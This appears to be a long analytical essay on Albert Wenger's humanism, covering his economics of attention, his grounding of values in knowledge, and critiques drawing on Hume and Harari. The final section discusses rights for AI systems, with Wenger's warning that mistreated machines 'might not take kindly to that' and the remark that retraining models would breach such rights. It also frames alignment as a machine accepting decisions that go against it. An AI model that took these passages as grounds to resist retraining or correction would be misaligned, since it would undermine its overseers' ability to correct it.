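# Albert Wenger's humanism as a value framework for an AI future

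## What does Wenger mean by humanism, and why does his book need it?

Albert Wenger is a venture capitalist who argues that people should respond to digital technology, including artificial intelligence, with a renewed humanism. His humanism is a system of values that centres on human agency and responsibility rather than anything divine, and holds that progress comes mainly from criticising and replacing ideas. He set out this view in *The World After Capital*, a book about how societies might leave the Industrial Age, and has continued to develop it on his blog, Continuations.

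Wenger grew up in Germany. According to his official biography, Union Square Ventures' *Albert Wenger*, he studied economics and computer science at Harvard, took a doctorate in information technology at MIT, and ran the bookmarking service del.icio.us until its sale to Yahoo. He is now a partner at the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures. mitte.ch's *What can AI do (and what can't it do)?*, the page for a talk he gave in October 2025, lists Coinbase, Etsy and Twitter among his investments. He is open about his financial interest in technology. In the *Preface* to *The World After Capital*, he writes that describing the future he wants will help him find companies that could bring it about, and that he is confident the book has made him a better investor. But not all of his proposals suit an investor. He told Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't* (2022) that patents should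 be harder to get.

### From scarce capital to scarce attention

The book's economic argument starts from an unusual definition of scarcity. In the chapter *Scarcity*, Wenger calls something scarce when there is less of it than people require to meet their needs, which he separates from wants (people need water and want champagne). Economists instead call a thing scarce if its price is above zero. Wenger objects that ownership alone could then make anything scarce. If one company owned the atmosphere and charged people to breathe, air would count as scarce although there was no less of it. Between scarcity and abundance he puts a stage called sufficiency, at which there is enough for everyone's needs but supplying it still takes real resources.

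On this measure, history looks like a series of binding constraints. In an interview for the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The World After Capital*, Wenger explained that food limited foragers, arable land limited farming societies, and capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure) limited industrial societies. Each shift followed a leap in technology and changed nearly everything about how people lived, from family structure to religion. Wenger thinks digital technology has started another such shift, because physical capital is now sufficient.

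Wenger defends that claim by going through human needs one at a time in the chapter on capital in *The World After Capital*. He argues that the oceans and quickly built desalination plants can provide drinking water, that cheap smartphones and wireless networks can support learning, and that meaning never depended on capital. When people's needs still go unmet, he argues, a shortage of physical capital is no longer the reason. He also allows that the climate crisis could make capital scarce again. Mexico City, for instance, has relied on aquifers that appear to be drying out, and it is too far from the sea for desalination.

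Wenger thinks attention has become scarce. In the chapter *Attention*, he defines it as time plus intentionality. A family can use the same two hours together to talk or to look at their phones. The supply of attention is finite because days have a fixed length and population growth is slowing towards a peak, and nobody can go back and redirect past attention. He thinks individuals give too little attention to their purpose in life, and humanity as a whole gives too little to climate change, pandemics and asteroids.

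Much of the missing attention is caught in what he calls the job loop, in which people sell their labour for wages and spend the wages on goods and services from other people who are selling their labour too. In the chapter *Trapped*, he estimates that a 40-hour job takes 35 percent of an American's waking hours, while media consumption takes over 60 percent (some of it simultaneous with other things). He credits the loop with unprecedented prosperity, but objects that advertising and social media now push people to outspend their neighbours, which locks them into jobs they hate. Industrial Age schooling and the belief that dignity comes from employment keep the loop in place.

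Wenger argues in *Limits of Capitalism* that markets will not correct this because the most important uses of attention have no price. Large asteroids strike millions of years apart, so there is no information for setting a price on detecting them. Early research is too far from any product to be priced, and there is no supply and demand for time with one's own children. He adds two political obstacles: digital markets concentrate wealth in a few firms, and the owners of capital use their influence on government to protect their position.

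His remedy consists of three freedoms. People have economic freedom if they could quit their jobs today and still pay for food, shelter and clothing, a test he put to readers in Continuations' *World After Capital*, a blog excerpt from the book. He would provide this freedom through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Informational freedom covers open access to information and control over one's own computing. In *Informational Freedom* he imagines a driver whose software agent compares offers from Uber and Lyft and accepts the better fare, which the companies' closed apps now prevent. Psychological freedom comes from personal practices that help people notice where their attention goes and redirect it. The three depend on each other. A basic income would pay for an internet connection, which gives people access to the world's knowledge, and they need to be free of constant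 agitation to contribute to that knowledge.

At least some of the freed attention would go into what Wenger, in *Power of Knowledge*, calls the knowledge loop, in which people learn something, use it to create something new and share the result for others to learn from. He hopes for a Knowledge Age built around this loop. In the book's *Conclusion*, he forecasts that about fifty years after a successful transition, the job loop will take up only about 20 percent of human attention, or less. He bases the number on agriculture, which he told Chicago Booth Review once took 80 percent of people's attention and now takes under 10 percent in developed economies. In the same piece, he set the goal for economically motivated activity a little higher, at 20 or 30 percent. The decline in agriculture shows that a huge contraction is possible, but not how far the next one will go, so the forecast is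 better read as a goal with a fifty-year timeline.

### What two sceptical hosts made of the thesis

The hosts of that podcast, the economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean, liked the book but questioned Wenger closely. Zingales agreed that markets allocate attention badly but thought Wenger had combined several different problems. Some are familiar market failures, since markets underproduce knowledge because it is a public good, and prices reflect rare disasters poorly. But a person who neglects friends or children knows what the time is worth and has misjudged it, which Zingales called an individual failure. Wenger replied that advertisers do put a price on attention. Platforms collect and resell it, and they design their systems to take as much as they can, so people don't meaningfully control their time. This reply works better for hours lost to a video feed than for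 the lawyer who stays late at the office, where Wenger has to rely on his argument about competitive spending.

Zingales also doubted that a basic income would produce knowledge. Universities select professors carefully before granting tenure and still worry that they will coast afterwards. He saw no reason to expect more from people whom nobody has selected, many of whom would rather play video games. Wenger answered that the scheme doesn't need everybody to do great work, only to give a larger share of people the chance to try. He pointed to mathematics, where results can't be patented, but reputation and a few prizes have been enough to motivate an extraordinary amount of new work. Zingales remained unconvinced, and after the interview he proposed looking at places with generous unemployment insurance to see how much recipients contribute to the knowledge loop. He also noted that they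 had not discussed how to pay for a basic income.

McLean worried about human nature, suggesting that advertising succeeds because it preys on the worst in people and that no system will change that. Wenger thought she was too negative. He said that greater freedom of all three kinds would make people better able to resist, and that economists draw large conclusions about human nature from a short stretch of history. She also recoiled from his view that privacy is incompatible with technological progress in the long run. He argues that someone may eventually be able to build a planet-destroying device at home, and that the rest of society has a legitimate interest in knowing about it.

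After Wenger left, both hosts returned to the premise that capital is sufficient. Zingales remarked that enough farmland for the whole world is little consolation to a starving child, and he was not sure that there is enough physical capital for everyone's healthcare. McLean argued that control of financial capital determines who benefits from physical capital. Wenger grants in the book that distribution is a problem but treats it as a separate one. This is a defensible use of "sufficient", but it means that people will still fight over capital in the world after capital.

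### Why an argument about attention needs values

Wenger's three freedoms would give people more attention, but his economics provides no basis for deciding what to do with it. When he says attention is misallocated, he assumes a standard for allocating it well. Economists can use prices as that standard for most goods, but Wenger rejects prices for the uses of attention he cares about most, so he has to find the standard elsewhere.

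His account of technology also leads to the need for values. New technology expands what people can do, for good and for ill, but doesn't determine which possibilities come about. Unglue.it's listing of the book, *World After Capital*, gives the old examples of fire, which warmed people and burned down forests, and steel, which was made into ploughs and swords. Wenger's modern example is YouTube, where anyone can publish to the whole world immediately and for free, so it carries both superb lessons in pure mathematics and videos that incite hatred. Human choices decide between such outcomes, and those choices need grounds, so the book opens, in *Part I*, by trying to base the future on "a clear set of values" before it discusses policy. Wenger credits much of his thinking here to the physicist David Deutsch and his book *The Beginning of Infinity*.

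Advances in AI have made the gap more obvious. In a later post on Continuations, *Abundant Artificial Attention?*, Wenger considers the objection that machines will soon supply all the attention anyone could want, ending the scarcity central to his argument. He accepts that this may happen, but he then asks what the machines' attention will be directed at, whether it will be human flourishing, and by whose definition. More machine attention leaves the need for values unchanged or increases it. In another Continuations post, on abundance, he mentions that he and his wife fund research on values and AI.

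Wenger also has a social reason for promoting humanism. He told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that religion once gave people a shared sense of belonging and work gave them a purpose, but that neither does so reliably now, and populists have offered a return to the past instead. He wants humanism to be a "base layer" of solidarity that people share while disagreeing about policy.

### Knowledge, critical inquiry and the values built on them

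In the chapter *Knowledge*, Wenger defines knowledge as information that humanity has recorded in a medium and improved over time. This includes art, music and literature. An unrecorded conversation doesn't count, because nobody who missed it can use it, and neither do computer logs that no one ever analyses, because nobody improves them. The DNA in a cell is not knowledge either, although a recorded genome sequence can become part of it once researchers find, say, a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer.

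In critical inquiry, people point out flaws in existing ideas and propose alternatives, and over time the better ideas survive. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. Wenger suggests that if nobody had challenged this theory, people might never have identified oxygen and nitrogen, or learned to make the fertiliser that now feeds much of the world. The process can take centuries and often goes wrong along the way. In *Humanism*, part of *The World After Capital*, he extends the idea well beyond science, counting competition between firms and democratic politics as forms of critical inquiry. For an individual, it means staying open to feedback despite confirmation bias.

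Wenger makes the process of criticism the central value of his humanism. His definition of knowledge includes the phrase "improved over time," so anyone who values knowledge in his sense already values the criticism that produces it.

*Promoting and Living Humanism* lists the nine values he arranges around this centre: solidarity, diversity, responsibility, non-violence, mindfulness, joyfulness, criticism, innovation and optimism. Criticism and innovation are the two halves of critical inquiry. Others make it possible. Mindfulness, for example, means experiencing emotions without losing the ability to analyse a problem, and optimism means believing that problems have solutions, because otherwise people will stop looking for them. Wenger justifies even non-violence in this way, arguing that bodily or mental harm reduces what a person can contribute to humanity. Joyfulness is the exception.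 Wenger says that moments of joy make life worth living, which is plausible, but he does not connect joy to knowledge.

Solidarity is more demanding because it requires people to see themselves as human first, with nationality, faith, gender and race "a distant second". Wenger concedes that this is easier for a white man living in the United States. He does not want to erase differences, and he thinks a shared commitment to solidarity allows people to celebrate diversity without fearing it.

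Wenger argues that responsibility follows from power. Only humans have knowledge, so humans must look after whales and not the reverse. He applies this principle to eating meat. Becoming vegetarian or vegan is acceptable, and so is working out how to grow meat in a laboratory, but continuing to eat animals while doing nothing about alternatives is not. The values on his list generally work this way, ruling out complacency but leaving people considerable freedom to choose what to do instead.

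Wenger deliberately leaves free speech off his list of nine values. He holds that it matters because critical inquiry cannot function without it, not as a value in itself. The same reasoning sets its limits. Someone who calls for violence against a minority is using speech to frighten others out of the conversation, so a society that cares about critical inquiry has grounds to restrict such calls. This protects less speech than a free-standing right would, and much depends on who applies the test. Wenger shows little trust in governments to do so. In the *Conclusion* he criticises both American parties for favouring state control over online speech, and he would rather give users software to filter platforms for themselves.

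### The quarrel with Harari

Wenger refined this account in response to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose *Homo Deus* treats humanism as a religion that has come to dominate all others and that leads people to put their own interests above those of every other species. In a mostly hostile review on Continuations, *Homo Deus by Yuval Harari (Book Review)*, Wenger answers the charge of selfishness by comparing humanity to an airline passenger who puts on an oxygen mask before helping others. A species that cannot meet its own needs cannot help others. He says this defence covers only needs and does not justify satisfying every want at other species' expense. He shares Harari's dismay at industrial meat production.

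His main objection is historical. Harari repeatedly cites Rousseau as a key influence on humanism, and criticises modern culture for its indulgence in feelings. But Rousseau, Wenger points out, was central to the Romantic movement against the Enlightenment, and Voltaire, who championed the Enlightenment, attacked him for it. To merge the two is to erase some two hundred years of secular humanist thought that never gave feelings first place. Wenger counts himself among Voltaire's followers. (Zingales, as it happens, heard Rousseau in Wenger's own circle of ideas: when McLean warmed to the thought that each age's scarcities shape what people take for human nature, he told her it was the myth of the noble savage.)

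The distinction matters for the future Harari describes, in which progress in AI and genetics undermines humanism and makes room for new creeds. Wenger thinks the same technologies make restoring humanism more important than ever, because people may soon take steps towards a posthuman or transhuman world and urgently need to understand what it means to be human. Machines that predict and manipulate feelings would threaten a humanism based on trust in feelings more than one based on knowledge. Machines that create knowledge themselves are a greater challenge to Wenger's version, and his book already accepts "neohumans", machines with artificial general intelligence, as possible full participants in the knowledge loop.

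An older disagreement underlies this one. Harari's earlier book *Sapiens* argues that all value systems, including humanism, rest on equally valid subjective stories. Wenger responds that the existence of knowledge gives humanism an objective basis, which the other stories lack.

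## Can the existence of knowledge support values that apply to everyone?

In *Sapiens*, Harari calls something "inter-subjective" if it exists only because many people share a belief in it, unlike natural phenomena, which exist whatever anyone believes. The state and money are examples, as Socialist Revolution's *Review of Sapiens by Yuval Noah Harari* explains, and Harari thinks humanism is another.

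Wenger highly recommends *Sapiens* but rejects this claim in his Continuations review, *Sapiens by Yuval Harari (Book Review)*. Harari writes that humanists consider the unique nature of *Homo sapiens* the most important thing in the world. Wenger tries to justify a special place for humans by pointing to knowledge, which he thinks makes people equal to each other and different from every other species.

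As it stands, this reply doesn't contradict Harari, who could accept that only humans record and improve information and still deny that this makes humans important. Wenger needs further steps to get from the fact to the values. He never numbers them, but across the book and the blog the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humans are so far the only species with knowledge.
2. Knowledge gives humans great power over their surroundings and over other species.
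3. Great power brings great responsibility.
4. Knowledge improves through critical inquiry.
5. Humans therefore have a responsibility to use their power well and to protect critical inquiry, whatever their culture or religion.

In a 2025 post on Continuations, Wenger defined a value as an assertion that some state of the world is good. Someone who values freedom asserts that, all else equal, a world where animals live in large natural habitats is better than one where they live in tiny cages. But all else is rarely equal, and larger habitats, for example, may mean moving people off the land. Wenger's values guide such decisions but don't fully determine them, because he refuses to give freedom a number and add up a score.

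Most direct replies to Wenger are readers' comments on his blog. One reader of the 2025 post objected that values are "assertions of subjective worth", which is close to Harari's position. Philosophers have written a great deal about this kind of argument but seem to have written little about Wenger's, so the objections from Hume and later philosophers are general ones applied to his case.

### Why knowledge, and not God, consciousness or emotion

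In another 2025 post on Continuations, Wenger writes that a basis for values must not depend on the divine, and that nobody should be able to dismiss it as one possible basis among many. He concludes that it has to be universal, applying to all humans, although they may still disagree about the values they build on it.

Wenger rejects three candidates for a basis of universal values in the next instalment of Continuations' *Philosophy Mondays*. The evidence for gods consists of stories, and religions began in particular regions and claimed to be universal only later, often through conquest. Consciousness is too poorly understood. Some philosophers attribute it to all matter, and others only to complex systems, perhaps only to those with language. Neuroscientists can trace emotions in the brain, but humans share them with other mammals, and Wenger points out that the animal world is extraordinarily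 violent and has never developed values.

Wenger's case against emotions is his weakest. He required a basis that applies to all humans, and emotions meet that requirement. His objection that other mammals have them too adds a new condition, that the basis must belong to humans alone. Pointing to the violence of animals doesn't help his case much either, because knowledge has given humans nuclear weapons. Hume, the best-known defender of a morality based on feeling, asked for more than raw emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he based morality on the approval and disapproval people feel once they set aside their own interests and take up a "common point of view", so the behaviour of animals such as wolves is not evidence against his view.

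Other proposed foundations for values also apply to everyone, so universality alone is not a reason to choose knowledge over them. Philosophy Now's *The Diversity of Morals by Steven Lukes* explains that Kant based a universal morality on the human capacity for reason and Hume based one on compassion. Wenger mentions Hobbes, who relied on agreement between rational agents, and Martha Nussbaum, who looks to universal human capabilities. The reason Wenger gives for choosing knowledge is its power.

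### A brain with a pencil and enough paper

The New Atlantis notes that Harari believes the life sciences are undermining liberal humanism. Wenger turned to computer science to defend it. In an early draft of the book on Continuations, he argued that a brain by itself is a finite state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads symbols one at a time, and each symbol moves it to a new state that depends only on that symbol and its current state. A human brain has a huge but fixed number of states. Wenger argued that the same brain, given an alphabet and something to write on, can do whatever a Turing machine can do. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an endless tape it can read and write.

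Wenger gives recognising palindromes of any length as an example of what a finite state machine cannot do. Suppose a machine with four states reads the strings a, aa, aaa, aaaa and aaaaa, restarting before each one. There are five strings and only four states, so at least two strings must leave the machine in the same state. Suppose they are aa and aaaa. Adding baa to each gives aabaa, which is a palindrome, and aaaabaa, which isn't. The machine reads baa from the same state both times, so it gives the same answer for both strings and is wrong about one. A machine with a million states fails in the same way on some pair among the first million and one strings of a's. A person with a pencil and enough paper can check a string of any length by crossing off the first and last letters if they match, and repeating until at most one letter is left.

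In the *Sapiens* review, Wenger says a person can compute anything a machine can, with the proviso that they have enough time, pencils and paper. Real people have limited amounts of all three. A brain with a thousand sheets of paper has a finite number of combinations of brain state and pencil marks, so strictly speaking it is also a finite state machine, with more states than the brain alone. Someone who crossed off a letter every second for seventy years, without sleeping, would cross off about 2.2 billion. Later generations could use written records to continue the work, but the total would still be finite.

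Wenger can reply that computer scientists also ignore finite memory when they call a laptop universal. People differ from dolphins in that a person could compute more if given more paper, while a dolphin could not use the paper at all. But a laptop can also follow rules and store symbols, so the computational argument gives humans no advantage over it. The draft also credits Turing with showing that humanity can compute anything that can be computed in the universe. Turing proved that one machine can imitate any other machine of its kind. The further claim that nothing in the universe can compute more is widely held but has not been proved.

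The published chapter of World After Capital leaves out the computational argument and keeps a simpler one. Animals can share what they learn only through communication, which is local and fleeting, and through evolution, which is very slow. Humans can combine the recorded work of strangers, so small improvements build up over centuries. This is a better argument because it concerns what people have done. It also accounts for the most likely counterexample, which is animals teaching each other to use tools. In an early blog post on the ideas behind World After Capital, Wenger acknowledges that sea otters probably do this, but he is fairly sure that no animal keeps a record outside its brain.

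### Does responsibility follow from power?

Wenger quotes Spider-Man to argue that power brings responsibility. He also cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that greater technological power calls for a broader ethics.

Responsibility requires power, which is why nobody blames dolphins for failing to stop overfishing. But power doesn't create responsibility by itself. Humans are responsible for whales only if it matters what happens to whales, and much of the moral argument depends on this further premise. Once Wenger grants it, the value comes from the whales' lives, and human knowledge explains why humans are the ones who have to protect them. Jonas's principle can't replace the premise, because it extends an existing ethics to new powers.

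The fact that only humans have knowledge doesn't help either. Humans are also the only species that runs advertising campaigns, but that doesn't make advertising a source of values. Wenger doesn't really need uniqueness anyway. His book accepts intelligent machines as participants in the knowledge loop, and in his post on knowledge for Continuations' *Philosophy Mondays* he adds that the same values will apply to them and to enhanced humans. The values can't depend on knowledge being unique to humans if they would still apply once machines have it too.

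The definition of knowledge raises another difficulty. In the early post, Wenger drew on David Deutsch and defined knowledge as information that people keep reproducing, whether or not it is true. The aether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light waves, counts as knowledge because people still teach it as a step towards Einstein. On this definition, the existence of knowledge is a plain fact, but astrology and astronomy are both knowledge. His later definition requires improvement over time, so somebody has to judge what is better. Scientists can judge this without moral assumptions by asking which theory explains or predicts more. Music and literature, which Wenger also counts as knowledge, have no comparable measure. He admits in the book that "better" implies universal values, and he derives those values from the power of knowledge and the responsibility attached to it.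 But if knowledge means improved information, he has already assumed a value in defining it, at least in the arts.

### From "is" to "ought"

Hume's objection to this kind of argument is that nobody can deduce a moral conclusion from premises that contain no moral terms. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* calls this "No-Ought-From-Is". Wenger repeatedly encountered the objection in *Science and the Good*, by the sociologist James Davison Hunter and the philosopher Paul Nedelisky. According to Christianity Today's summary, they conclude that nearly four centuries of attempts to base morality on science have failed.

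Wenger answers Hunter and Nedelisky in three posts titled *From Is to Ought*. In the first, on Continuations, he agrees that nobody will find morality by studying neurons, but he thinks they overlook how moral rules and facts affect each other over time. He compares rules and facts to supply and demand, neither of which explains prices alone. He suggests that some moral rules make deadly or damaging outcomes less common. Judaism and Islam forbid pork, and pigs carry trichinosis, which can kill. Most cultures forbid incest, and children of close relatives have more birth defects. Many religions also condemn suicide.

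Wenger gives death a special status because it is irreversible. Someone who chooses reading over exercise today can choose differently tomorrow, but death removes every future choice. He borrows the mathematical term "absorbing state" for a condition like this, which nobody can leave after entering. Other examples are bankruptcy for a gambler and extinction for a species.

Absorbing states make averages misleading, which Wenger connects to ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if the average across many people matches what one person experiences over a long time. For example, a bet might triple a gambler's money half the time and take all of it otherwise. (The figures here and in the next paragraph are illustrations, not Wenger's.) If everyone keeps betting everything, the average amount held after ten rounds should be about 58 times the original stake, but on average 1,023 out of every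 1,024 gamblers will be broke.

Small risks also add up. A society with a 1 percent risk of ruin each year has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. If it cuts the risk to 0.1 percent, its chance rises to 90 percent. But even the safer society has only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, and any fixed annual risk will eventually bring the chance close to zero. A society that hopes to last indefinitely has to keep lowering the risk. If it began at 1 percent and halved the risk every century, it would have about a 13 percent chance of escaping ruin forever.

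Wenger infers that moralities that reduce the likelihood of absorbing states will last longer than others. For whole societies this follows almost directly, since a morality needs living people to practise it. It is less clear for individuals, because everybody dies eventually and some of the most durable moralities honour martyrs and soldiers.

The larger problem is that Wenger has explained why people might accept these rules, but not why they should. Even if the danger of trichinosis explains the ban on pork, that explanation gives no reason to keep the ban when proper cooking removes the danger. A practice's long survival doesn't justify it either, since slavery lasted for thousands of years.

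Wenger raises this objection himself, and in the second post he states that longevity is not good in itself. An answer appears near the end of the first post, in a passage that Wenger says Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote as a completion. The passage argues that morality requires people to avoid absorbing states because knowledge is the basis of values and takes time to accumulate, and absorbing states cut that accumulation short. This argument relies on Wenger's earlier posts to support the disputed claim that knowledge is the basis of values. It also has the strange implication that murder is wrong because it interrupts the growth of knowledge, whereas most people think it is wrong because of what it does to the victim.

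According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interpreters disagree about how much Hume meant to rule out. Most in the twentieth century thought that he ruled out any inference from facts alone to an "ought". Others think he meant that reason can't discover virtue and vice without help from feeling, and that people who already have moral feelings can draw moral conclusions from facts. This gentler reading leaves room for the interaction Wenger describes, but only if feelings come first, and Wenger has rejected emotions as a basis. Hume wrote, "'Tis not contrary to reason for me to chuse my total ruin". People who avoid ruin already care about something they would lose. Nearly everyone does, so this hardly weakens Wenger's practical advice, but it means that the "ought" comes from what people care about.

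### Three principles and a test for philosophy

In the second post, on Continuations, Wenger argues that moralities also affect how many resources a society has. In Laos, he saw monks collecting rice in alms bowls. Their order lets them own only eight things, including the bowl. In medieval Europe, vellum was so scarce that scribes wrote religious texts on top of older philosophical ones. After the Second World War, West Germany's market economy pulled far ahead of East Germany's, and a good part of the extra wealth went into universities and new products. Wenger again concedes that resources aren't good in themselves, but says people need them to free up time for learning and to build instruments such as microscopes. They will always need more, because new knowledge creates new problems. For example, farming brought people close to animals and their viruses, and fossil fuels warmed the climate.

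Buddhist monks are an awkward example for Wenger. Buddhism has lasted about 2,500 years, and its monasteries preserved and copied texts for much of that time. A society evidently needs resources to advance knowledge, but it can do well even when some of its members give up nearly everything. The principle works better as a requirement for societies than as a rule for each person.

Wenger adds the critical process in the third post, on Continuations, because a society can have time and resources and still stagnate if nobody may challenge bad ideas. He blames the medieval church for centuries of stagnation and calls the Plague, which killed about a third of people, almost an absorbing event. Yet Europe's population recovered, so the Plague shows how much a society can lose and still come back. The three posts together give him what he calls a universal moral core:

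- Avoid absorbing states.
- Mobilize resources.
- Sustain the critical process.

He compares humanity to a team in a game that could go on forever. The team has to keep playing, field its strongest players and keep improving its strategy. The comparison is sound because a society has to keep lowering its risk of ruin to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, and it can't do that unless it keeps finding and correcting its mistakes.

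Wenger also wants a way to get rid of bad philosophical ideas. Scientists eventually drop theories that explain too little, but philosophers go on studying texts however much harm the ideas in them have done, which he thinks is one reason moral progress lags behind technology. Physicists also keep some discarded ideas, such as the aether, which is his own example, but they no longer believe them. *Philosophy Mondays* begins by describing philosophy as ideas that help people live by motivating them and informing their decisions. Wenger therefore considers a philosophical idea good if it helps humanity progress, and he defines progress as a growing ability to reduce tradeoffs. For instance, a plot of land can't be both a cornfield and a city, but if farmers learn to grow the same corn on half the land, there is room for both.

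This describes technological progress well but moral progress poorly. Abolishing slavery was moral progress if anything was, yet it took away the slaveholders' unpaid labour and left them with a burden they had previously forced on others. Economic historians could study whether abolition reduced tradeoffs overall, but slavery would have been wrong whatever they found. Philip Kitcher's (2022) account fits abolition better. He sees moral progress as overcoming problems in the current situation, especially exclusion, in which people ignore the complaints of the oppressed, and false consciousness, in which the oppressed accept society's view of them and don't complain. On this account, abolition was progress because it addressed complaints that slaveholders had ignored.

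Wenger could reply that slavery also violates his third principle, because it shuts people out of the critical process. This is his best answer, but it depends on whose criticism counts. *Vindicating universalism*, a paper forthcoming in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, raises a similar problem for Kitcher and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Both try to judge moral changes by whether the method behind them was free of bias, and the paper argues that this test already assumes a moral principle, universalism. Slaveholders could hold lively debates among themselves, and anyone who calls those debates defective for excluding enslaved people already believes that enslaved people deserved a hearing.

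Hunter and Nedelisky complain more generally that practitioners of the new science of morality replace moral goodness with "the merely useful". These practitioners can say what people should do given some goal, but not which goals people should have. Nedelisky (2021), in *A Discussion of “Science and the Good”*, adds that goodness may be a basic element of reality that nobody could analyse into anything simpler. Wenger doesn't have to accept that, but the complaint about usefulness applies to him. People who want knowledge to grow should protect criticism, but Wenger still has to show why someone who doesn't want knowledge to grow is making a moral mistake.

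Wenger also argues for universal values without relying on knowledge. In a post on Continuations, he asks how humanity could survive without any. If somebody built the planet-destroying device he has warned about, everyone would need to agree not to use it. This establishes a need for shared values, but not an objective basis for them. Some people have objected that a group holds together only against outsiders, so all of humanity could never agree. He replies that there will always be a few people who would destroy the world, and possibly aliens, to unite against.

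The need for agreement suggests an easier way to defend the three principles. Almost anyone with a goal for the future, such as saving souls, raising children or proving theorems, needs people to survive, needs resources and needs some way to notice mistakes. People with very different values can therefore accept all three principles as means to their own ends, without first agreeing that knowledge is the basis of morality. This defence would suit the principles, which Wenger keeps few and general because he fears that detailed rules would produce a monoculture that could not withstand shocks. But it would make them less than a full morality, since a cruel society needs to survive, gather resources and correct its mistakes as much as a kind one does.

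## What would this humanism ask of people and of intelligent machines?

In the conclusion to *World After Capital*, Wenger asks what a superintelligence, a future intelligence far beyond our own, would learn about humanist values from how people behave now. He first raised the question in *Preparing for Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, while the book was still a draft. The post is undated, but it mentions a video of the company Boston Dynamics mistreating a robot, which probably places it around 2016. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, were then warning that such a machine could be catastrophic. Wenger chose to look at human conduct rather than go over their arguments.

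### The lessons in human conduct

Wenger begins with animals and calls industrial meat production the biggest human failing towards other species. He eats meat and counts himself as part of the problem. He doesn't explain why this would matter to a machine, but a superintelligence would relate to humans roughly as humans relate to farm animals, which we have mostly used for our own convenience.

He considers the treatment of other people more important still. In the post he worries about discrimination based on biological difference, which he says would be a terrible thing for superintelligent machines to learn. Such machines would have no human biology, so they could use the same reasoning to discriminate against all humans. In the book he adds national and religious differences, and admits that people are also doing poorly at critical inquiry. He includes transhumans among those who might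 learn from human behavior. These are people who have enhanced themselves through gene editing or brain implants, and who might become superintelligent too.

Wenger's last case is the treatment of machines. He calls the Boston Dynamics video "not a good start". The robot had no general intelligence, so by his standard nobody violated its rights. His complaint makes more sense as a worry about the habits people form and the example they set.

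### Why he calls machines "new humans"

Wenger thinks machines with artificial general intelligence should have human rights because he thinks they will be human. In the early post, he deliberately calls them humans because they will have access to the same power of knowledge. In the book, he calls them neohumans and says humans are human because they can create and use knowledge, a test that doesn't depend on biology.

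The post also argues that a machine doesn't need emotions to qualify, because people vary widely in how they handle emotions, as psychopathy shows. The book is more cautious. On whether a neohuman would need emotions or consciousness, it says only that they need not resemble the human kind. This caution is an improvement, because people with psychopathy may feel no remorse, but they feel pain and can enjoy a meal. Their case doesn't show that a being with no feelings at all would have rights.

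In the last of his *From Is to Ought* posts on Continuations, Wenger instead describes artificial intelligences as "new species" that have access to knowledge and may eclipse humans in power. The change of word affects the argument because human rights would cover the machines by definition if they were humans, but someone has to make the case for extending those rights to another species.

Current systems may already meet the test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the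 approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude had learned from recorded mathematics and helped create a new result that others can learn from, so it took part in the knowledge loop. Wenger wrote on Continuations in 2025 that intelligent machines help develop knowledge further.

Wenger needs the word "general", because otherwise a program that only predicted the shapes of proteins would have human rights. But he has no test for it. In the early post he wrote that there is no great way to tell when someone has built a general intelligence, and that the best-known attempt is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. A proof doesn't settle the matter, since brilliance in one field is weak evidence of ability in others. Wenger fears that people will create a large class of new humans, fail to recognise them and mistreat them. In the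 early post, though not in the book, he added a prudential reason for concern, that they and their descendants "might not take kindly to that". If he is right, the uncertainty about Claude is already a practical problem, because Anthropic copies and retrains its models in ways that human rights would forbid if they were people.

The test also puts the status of some humans in doubt. A newborn baby can't create or use recorded knowledge, and neither can someone with very advanced dementia. Fasel argues in *Robot Rights without Human Frights* that the main threat to human status comes from arguments that base the rights of AI on its individual characteristics, and Wenger's argument is of this kind. Wenger could reply that knowledge belongs to humanity as a whole and that every member shares the standing it gives. This would protect the baby, but he would then have to say what group a machine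 belongs to, and whether one model that passed the test would secure rights for every other model.

### What whales have that a machine might lack

Other humanists base morality on the capacity to feel. The 2022 Amsterdam Declaration, a statement of humanist principles reproduced in Humanist Perspectives' *artificial intelligence and humanism in action*, grounds morality in "the ability of living things to suffer and flourish". Philosophers call a being sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. In the debate on machine rights, OpenGlobalRights' *Delinking the “human” from human rights* describes a suggestion that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could extend to some sentient non-humans. If moral standing depends on sentience, people have duties to whales for the whales' own sake, but none to a machine that feels nothing, even if it can prove theorems.

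Whales are a problem for Wenger because they have no knowledge, so knowledge can't make them worth protecting. He seems to accept another source of worth, since he gives more freedom for caged animals as an example of a value, and those animals have no knowledge either.

Wenger could repair the view by using two tests. Knowledge would determine who has responsibilities, and sentience would determine who can be wronged. Most humans would pass both. A machine with knowledge but no feelings would have duties and perhaps a part in making decisions, but switching it off would not wrong it. Wenger would then have to give up the claim that knowledge alone gives machines rights, and he would have to rely on consciousness, which he rejected as a basis for values.

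### Alignment as a share in governance

AI researchers usually describe alignment as the problem of making AI systems act on values or intentions that people can accept. In his 2025 Continuations post defining values, Wenger suggests framing it instead as a search for "intelligences that are willing to be part of governance that includes humans".

This follows from Wenger's refusal to score values and add them up. He thinks no formula can settle every conflict between values such as animals' freedom and people's property, so engineers have none to build into a machine, and alignment can't just mean calculating correctly. People therefore need procedures for deciding hard cases together, and a powerful machine has to take part in those procedures or it will override them. People can judge whether the machine is aligned by what it does when a decision goes against it.

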